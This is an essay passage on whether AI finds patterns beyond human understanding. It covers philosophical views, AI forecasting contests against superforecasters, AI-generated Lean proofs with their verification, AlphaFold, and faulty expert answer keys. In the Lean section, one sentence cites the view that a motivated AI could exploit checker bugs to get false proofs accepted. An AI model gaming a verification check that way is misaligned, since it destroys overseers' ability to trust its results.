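These studies make a good case that many "invisible" patterns had simply gone unnoticed. Nobody had thought to count the branches in men's and women's retinas, or to ask whether judges go easier on people with full faces. Once a machine had shown that a pattern existed, people found part of it with ordinary measurements and words.

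These successes give much less reason to think that people could learn the rest, because each method selects for what people can name, measure or copy. But failing the teachability filter doesn't show that 97.6% of the candidate chess concepts are beyond us. Many of them were probably not real concepts, just sets of weights that happened to fit the positions used to find them. The student was also another program, which may fail to learn things that a person could, or learn things that a person could not.

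Well before these experiments, Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some truths are beyond human understanding. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property. A monkey can never understand what an electron is, and McGinn expects human minds to have limits too, because our brains are also products of evolution. His main example is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. He thinks this property is a natural one that a different kind of mind might easily understand.

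The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He starts from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He thinks human thought is universal in the same way, and that we can make up for our slowness and poor memory with paper and computers. If he is right, a machine could be faster than us and remember more, but it could not have a kind of idea that we are unable to understand.

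The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from running a program to understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person could do every multiplication in a network that predicts sex from retinal images and get the patient's sex right, without knowing why the answer was right. Deutsch would agree that this is not understanding, so he also needs the claim that whatever the network has found has an explanation a person could understand. The universality of computers does not establish that claim.

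Daniel Dennett pointed out a weakness in McGinn's comparison with monkeys. A monkey cannot understand the question about electrons, let alone the answer. We do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness, so our position is not much like the monkey's. It is also hard to see what would prove McGinn right, since a long failure to understand something could also mean that it is merely difficult.

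The patterns in this research mostly fall outside the dispute. McGinn's claim is about concepts we cannot form. If the rest of the retinal signal consists of many weak cues, we could still understand it, even though there are too many cues for us to survey. Deutsch would add that we can use a computer to add them up.

Evidence in McGinn's favour would be a distinction that a model relies on, that holds in new data, and that another model learns easily, but that talented people fail to learn despite long practice and the best explanations anyone can offer. The chess study comes closest, because another program had already learned every concept, and even the most successful grandmaster still missed about four puzzles in ten. But the players studied only a handful of examples, and only briefly, while human beginners need longer than that to learn most chess ideas.

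## Do machines now forecast better than the best people?

Machines now forecast the events of the next few months about as well as the best people do, but nobody has shown that machines do better. The best people were still clearly ahead in mid-2025.

Machines are usually compared with superforecasters, people who have proven to be among the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting is a cleaner test than most of the medical studies because the outcome hasn't happened yet when people and machines answer, so it can't leak into a model's training. Once the outcome is known, people can check who was right without having to follow the machine's reasons.

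### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long piece of research. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how a system from the company Cassi does this:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
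2. It retrieves recent documents and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several forecasts come from more than one language model.
4. Another model reads the reasoning behind those forecasts and settles on a final probability.
5. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. If the system's answer is far from the price, a model reviews the answer and may change it.

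The AI company xAI used a much simpler method. It gave its model the question, web search and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. In January 2026 the two systems were tied.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, with 212 sources cited, and took five minutes and cost $8 to produce. Among its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would keep using a preventive spray against a mild illness, and that nobody counts colds well enough to confirm a fall. A system from another start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three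 could be wrong in the same way.

Language models are poor forecasters when they can't look things up. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that closed after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Giving every question the same probability of about 32%, the overall share that ended in "yes", would have scored 0.216. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. Li and colleagues did not run the same models with a search engine, so their study can't show how much searching would have helped.

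### From clearly behind to level on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a continuing public test that scores AI systems against superforecasters. It has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, and "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

The superforecasters' Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, was about 0.085. Bastani and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model released in October 2024, a score of 0.117, which would have had to fall by about a quarter to match the superforecasters' score. A year later, a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, roughly halving the gap. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected machines to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November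 2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In early results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

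"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap like theirs about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%, which leaves a fair chance that they are somewhat worse than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with machines matching the superforecasters than with machines beating them.

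### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which ten professional forecasters and a field of bots (automated forecasters) answer the same new questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of ten leading bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

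100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm and both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for each contest. The third column translates it into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

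| Contest | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 94% of the time. The p-value also implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The contest therefore rules out a lead as large as the professionals had in 2025, but either side could still have a modest lead.

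The individual rankings favour people a little more. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. With 274 bots competing, a few should have ranked high by luck alone, so the professionals' hold on the top four places is some evidence of skill. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots into one team, instead of ten good ones, the score fell to −12.08.

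The Metaculus Cup is a looser event, open to anyone, with about fifty questions a season. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, late in the summer Cup, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the top ten people in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer, which suggests that luck decides many of the places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

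### Whether the comparison with superforecasters is fair

The sharpest criticism of the July announcement came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the human scores on ForecastBench all date from July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The machines keep improving and answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered.

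To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions with known outcomes and the market scored 0.100, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.022 on later questions.

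This comparison assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on any set of questions, but Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market's forecast is uncertain. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions, however, changed their score by less than 0.001. Markets may also have changed over time, which is harder to correct for. Prediction markets have grown into an industry worth billions since 2024, and if their prices are now harder to beat, the old baseline makes people look better relative to machines than they are.

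Much of the objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because the professionals there answer the same new questions as the bots and can read each other's comments. In July, Good Judgment cited those contests in support of human forecasters, saying they had always won "by a large margin". Metaculus has since published its two closest results. The first, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), appeared in September. The contests still don't test how well people and machines revise a forecast over months.

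ForecastBench was due to get new superforecasts in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. Good Judgment expects the update merely to "reset the clock" if the superforecasters again work alone and answer only once.

The choice of questions may also favour machines. Half of ForecastBench consists of dataset questions. On a question about next month's temperature, for example, a system that can download a century of records has an advantage. Good Judgment says some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters say AI does well where data are plentiful but struggles with geopolitical judgement where data are sparse.

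That criticism limits what the scores mean but doesn't make them wrong. Someone who wants to know next month's temperature has no reason to care whether forecasting it took judgement. But a diplomat should not assume that a system will forecast a border dispute as well as its average score suggests, because that average includes questions about temperatures and share prices.

### Whether anyone beats the market price

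Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see each market question with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so they can do well by copying that price. Dominus calculated how well copying does on the benchmark's Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The figures are from August 2026, and those for ForecastBench's own models are typical scores.

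| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day the forecast is due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without seeing the market price, ForecastBench's own models barely beat answering 50% to every question. When they are shown the price, they do slightly worse than if they had repeated it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

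Cassi's system and the superforecasters both score above the copying line, so they seem to add information that the price lacks, but this could be luck. Good Judgment quotes a superforecaster who says that, with enough evaluations, some system will eventually pass the human mark "by chance". Dominus tested 527 entries against the price on the due date. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better.

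Without that correction, the superforecasters and Cassi's system do beat the price, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without it because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which drew attention in July because it had already topped the table, partly on the same questions. Testing both on new questions would settle whether they beat the price.

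Language models without prices or web search forecast much worse than markets, even when their forecasts are combined. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 208 questions from the market Manifold. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, while the market's closing price scored 0.098. The closing price reflects news that was unavailable to the models. But even against the market's prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, the models' error was about twice as large.

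Some of the models' apparent skill was also memory, since most of them did better on questions whose outcomes could have been in their training data. On 94 questions that closed after every model's training had ended, the models' average forecast had an AUC of 0.498, no better than guessing. Weighting the models unequally improved the Brier score from 0.313 to 0.241, and models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights.

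A system with web search can do better, but it may do so by finding the market's opinion. The *Financial Times* tested one on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise or cut interest rates. By Good Judgment's account, the system only matched the market, and it wrote in explaining one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters did better, but only slightly, since a forecast of 92% gets a Brier score of 0.0064 when the event happens and a forecast of 100% gets 0. Had the cut not come, their forecast would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

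Copying the market price is fine if you only want an accurate number, but a person who defers to a machine that does this is deferring to the bettors. The machine's record on market questions is also weak evidence of how well it forecasts when nobody is betting.

Several start-ups cite profits as evidence that their systems beat the market. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but these are the founders' own claims, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even if the claims are true, they don't show that the systems forecast better than superforecasters. To make money, a bot only has to beat whoever takes the other side of the bet, and it can search hundreds of small markets for mispriced bets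 while a person studies one. The first founder said he could not repeat the gain because his AI had already taken the easy profits.

### Questions where the skill may not carry over

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they take a particular action, but most forecasting contests don't include such conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

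A correct conditional forecast can mislead because it does not isolate the effect of a choice. Suppose half of all elections take place in a recession, and the opposition wins 80% of those but only 30% of the others. Suppose also that the economy is bad a year later in 70% of the recession cases and 10% of the others, whoever wins. The correct forecast is then a 54% chance of a bad economy if the opposition wins and 23% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition ruins economies, although in this example who wins has no effect on the economy.

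To answer the causal question, a forecaster has to compare cases that were alike before the election. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast one by one, but an AI can forecast many at once. Its accuracy is hard to check because history happens only once. The institute's researchers therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Success there would show that a system can tell causes from associations, though only in a simple world with fixed rules.

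Forecasters also struggle to predict the progress of AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year, according to Alexander. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists the announcement, made by a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude.

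One such miss proves little, since events that well-calibrated forecasters rate at 5% should happen one time in twenty. The concern is that forecasters keep missing in the same direction. Alexander writes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem. Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability fit his account. In a survey published in February 2026, which Good Judgment describes, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The announcement of likely parity came five months later. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, and in late August a bot was leading it.

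A possible reason is that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because most things change slowly. This works well in tournaments about elections and oil prices but may work badly in a field that is speeding up. A machine that learned from the same tournaments would make the same mistake, so its agreement with superforecasters would be no reason to trust the forecast more.

There is even less evidence about distant or unprecedented events. Alexander used two AI forecasters to estimate the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems are not good at this kind of question, but admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

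### Hidden patterns or wider search

None of these results implies that machines see patterns people cannot, because the machines read far more than the human forecasters and were about as accurate.

De Neufville thinks the machines' main advantage is the speed and breadth of their research. He estimates that a language model can do work in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. People often rely on judgement because they lack time to look everything up, and a machine can replace some of that judgement with counts of how often similar things happened before. De Neufville also reports that the machines sometimes misapply probability, give their own reasoning too much weight and miss connections that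 other forecasters would make.

Averaging eight forecasts probably also helps, because it removes some of the random variation between them, as averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists did in Goldberg's study. Language models may help less with purely numerical questions. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting programs left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

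Readers can check the reasons and sources in the written explanation that comes with an AI forecast, but Xu and colleagues warn that a system's conclusion may not follow from the steps it wrote down. A model could in principle pick up a faint pattern across thousands of news reports and then justify its forecast with ordinary arguments instead.

Researchers could test where a machine's advantage comes from by giving superforecasters the documents it had collected and asking both for a probability. If the advantage disappeared, it had come from the search. If the machine still forecast better, researchers could average several forecasts from each superforecaster to see whether consistency explained the rest. Only an advantage that remained after both steps would suggest that the machine had found something in the documents that people had missed.

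### What superhuman forecasting would look like

A machine that only matches superforecasters is already useful. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, so few people ever consult one. On the kinds of question that the contests cover, a machine that matches them for a few dollars gives almost everybody else good reason to defer to its judgement.

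Machines would have superhuman skill if they repeatedly beat the best people on new questions by more than luck could explain. If the true gap were as small as the 0.26 points seen in the summer contest, Metaculus would need over a thousand times as many questions to detect it reliably. It would detect a ten-point gap within a season or two.

There may not be room for machines to forecast much better than the best people. Suppose everything anyone could know today makes an event 70% likely. Even a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, will average a Brier score of 0.21 on such events. Kapoor and Narayanan, who compiled the list of leakage errors, think trained people are already close to this limit in geopolitics. Astral Codex Ten quotes their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" there, particularly teams of them.

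Nobody has measured the limit, so the best evidence will be whether the machines' scores keep rising once they pass the human level. Alexander, who usually disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, calls this a great test and expects a decisive answer by about the middle of 2028. The Metaculus results don't yet show whether the scores will keep rising or level off. The bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then one more point by the summer, which Wilson found too small a change to distinguish from luck.

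## What do AI's discoveries in science and mathematics show?

AI has solved problems in mathematics and biology that people had failed to solve for decades. People can accept most of these results without deferring much to the AI, because they can check them independently. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, researchers can test a protein's predicted shape in a laboratory, and physicists can redo a calculation. There is no comparable way to check judgements about which research is worth doing.

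### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out an argument in enough detail for a computer to check every step against the rules of logic. Such proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

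Most mathematicians who work with formal proofs use a program called Lean. *Lean*, a set of slides by the program's creator, Leo de Moura, gives the example of proving that 3 is odd. The proof requires a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts the proof if you supply 1 and rejects it if you supply 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

A small part of the program, called the kernel, does this checking, and the result doesn't depend on who or what suggested the number. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". Even if a model failed 999 times in 1,000, the one proof that passed would be as good as any other.

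In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. It implies that extreme focusing is brief and that waves focus much less sharply at a typical moment. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof a day after the original.

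In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, along with Lean versions. The result is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both use every product that takes one number from each row and column. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20 by 20 grid has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

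Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n by n grid takes at least 2 to the power c × (log n)<sup>4/3</sup> additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This grows faster than any fixed power of n, because n<sup>k</sup> equals 2 to the power k × log n, and c × (log n)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually exceeds k × log n however large k is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is enough for the same conclusion.

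The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to the value given by a simple formula. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no paper accompanied the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

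On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, Torres writes, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Nobody could have read Alpöge's proof in that time, but volunteers confirmed it within a day. To accept Masullo's draft, a reader would have had to trust him or work through 940 pages.

### What people still have to check

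Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

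That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. Writing a statement that is easier to prove than the one intended is more dangerous. For example, if a definition accidentally imposes conditions that nothing can meet, any claim about the things it defines is true, and an AI may prove it in a few lines.

Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing an AI-written proof. The following table shows how *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered them. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

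| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | The proof is of a different theorem | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | The files contain errors or gaps | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The code quietly changes a definition or adds an assumption | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a copy that relied only on Mathlib |
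| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through | Several separately written checkers accepted it |

The fourth question matters because past bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. But he notes that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several AI results without one had failed.

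Using separate checkers reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) reports that one checker took only 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the 61.6-gigabyte proof file.

Many AI results haven't had such careful treatment. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the solutions had complete Lean certificates, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

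By November, Buzzard had counted 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that it did.

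A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for that one space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check* (2026) points out that OpenAI also claims in its six papers that there are infinitely many such spaces.

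Just checking the statement of a theorem can take a lot of work. The company Axiom had its AI write a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

You can therefore accept these theorems without trusting the AI's mathematical judgement. Most people can't read Lean, so they still have to defer to the experts who vetted each theorem's statement and to checking programs that other people wrote.

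### Whether the proofs contain ideas beyond people

The Riemann proof surprised experts. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the mathematician Terence Tao said in October 2026 that the problem was still beyond AI, and that he expected people and AI together to make more progress around 2050. In March, Tao had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

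As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares it to the way the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching many more moves than a person could. Torres quotes a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. These are early impressions of a proof nobody has read in full, but they suggest that the AI's advantage was the breadth of its search.

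The proof is unsurveyable in the sense defined earlier, since people can check any step of it but cannot hold all 17 million lines in mind. That doesn't show that the proof contains anything people could not understand if someone explained it.

Some of the October proofs look strange to experts. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. Her husband quotes her describing part of OpenAI's proof as "some alien craziness" (Aaronson, 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*). But many of her complaints were about bad writing, such as irrelevant citations and claims scattered across the paper, which can make a proof look more alien than it is.

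People have already turned at least one of AI's discoveries into mathematics that people can follow. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, a problem that researchers had been stuck on for decades. They credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas, and their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

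### Predictions that a laboratory can test

Biologists can check a prediction against an experiment, although they have nothing like Lean. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

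Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report the system's results in CASP, a contest that tests methods on answers they have not seen. Teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

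AlphaFold relies partly on a cue that biologists already knew. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to change together across related species. AlphaFold combines many such cues with what it has learned from the known structures of other proteins, and it does this far better than people could.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. This hardly matters to a biologist who only needs the shape and can test it, but it matters more to one who wants to know what will happen when the protein changes shape or carries a mutation, because the answer may depend on physics that AlphaFold does not model.

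AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score, but Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with laboratory data and found that even some with very high scores were wrong in their overall shape or in local details. They describe the predictions as "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them. A biologist who uses a prediction without testing it is deferring to AlphaFold because of its record, which is safer for proteins similar to those it has predicted well.

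### Patterns that people went on to explain

In mathematics, machine learning has sometimes pointed to a pattern that people then explained or proved. One example is the "murmurations" of elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime number p, you can count the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. The count is usually near p. For this curve and p = 5, there are seven such pairs, and mathematicians record the difference 5 − 7 = −2.

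Each curve also has a rank, which measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. Programs had learned to predict the rank from the list of differences. *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov, 2022) then averaged the differences at each prime across many curves of the same rank and similar complexity. When plotted, the averages rose and fell in waves whose shape depended on the rank. These waves are called murmurations, after the swirling flocks that starlings form.

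Anyone who looks at the plot can see the waves, and the data behind it were public. Mathematicians hadn't noticed the pattern because they had never averaged the numbers in this way. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for similar waves in modular forms, a closely related family of functions. Her proof does not depend on whatever the earlier programs had learned.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a link between two ways of describing a knot. One uses the geometry of the space around the knot, including its volume. The other uses algebra, and produces a whole number called the signature. They worked in four steps:

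1. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements, and it did much better than chance.
2. They checked which measurements influenced its predictions most, and three stood out.
3. The mathematicians on the team combined the three into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it differs from twice the signature by at most a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant.
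4. They tried to prove the conjecture, found knots for which it was false, and proved a corrected version that also takes into account how narrow the space around the knot can get.

The first conjecture had agreed with several large collections of knots, sampled in different ways. In medicine, that would count as successful external validation. But a single exception disproves a statement about all knots, and the team found exceptions only because they tried to prove the conjecture.

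Ernest Davis, in a 2021 review of the paper, argues that the network played a small role in the knot result and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He may be right, since the final relation involves only a few quantities. The result therefore shows that a network can usefully direct people's attention, but it is weak evidence that the network found a pattern they could not have found with simpler tools.

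### When the experts' answers may be wrong

A different problem is that the experts who write the answers used to judge an AI can make mistakes. If physicists give a model a calculation and its answer differs from theirs, they may mark it wrong when the error is in their own solution.

A faulty answer key can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose experts wrote the key to a 50-question test and got three answers wrong. A model that gets those three questions right, and 46 of the other 47, has 49 correct answers but scores only 46. A worse model that makes the same three errors as the experts, and also gets 46 of the others right, has 46 correct answers but scores 49. Once a model is about as accurate as the key, its score depends as much on the key's errors as on its own.

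Rechecking the disputed answers solves only part of the problem, because it misses errors that the model and the experts share. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

The experts' agreement can be wrong too. Computer scientists write the number of steps needed to multiply two n by n grids of numbers as about n<sup>ω</sup>. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω is 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A year earlier, a test based on expert opinion would probably have marked 9/4 wrong.

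OpenAI's models had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, which many researchers had assumed in order to prove other results. Experts' shared beliefs about open questions are thus an unreliable standard for judging an AI that may know better. But experts can still usefully follow an argument and find errors in it, even when they could not have produced it themselves. Physicists who disagree with a model about a calculation can compare the two versions line by line, and may then recognise that the mistake was theirs.

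### Judging which research matters

If a model and an expert disagree about a calculation, people can redo it. A disagreement about which of two research projects to pursue is harder to settle, because nobody may know the answer for years and the rejected project may never be tried.

A test of research judgement would therefore have to rely on experts' opinions. Researchers could, for example, ask a model to choose the better of two proposals and compare its choices with the experts' choices. If the experts pick the better proposal 75% of the time, a model with perfect judgement would agree with them 75% of the time, and a model that guessed at random would agree 50% of the time.

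A model that copied the experts, including their mistakes, would agree with them every time and score higher than a model with perfect judgement. A high score would therefore show that a model shares the experts' taste, but not that its judgement is better than theirs. A score near 50% would be more informative, because a very good model could score that low only if the experts were doing little better than guessing, in which case the test would measure nothing.

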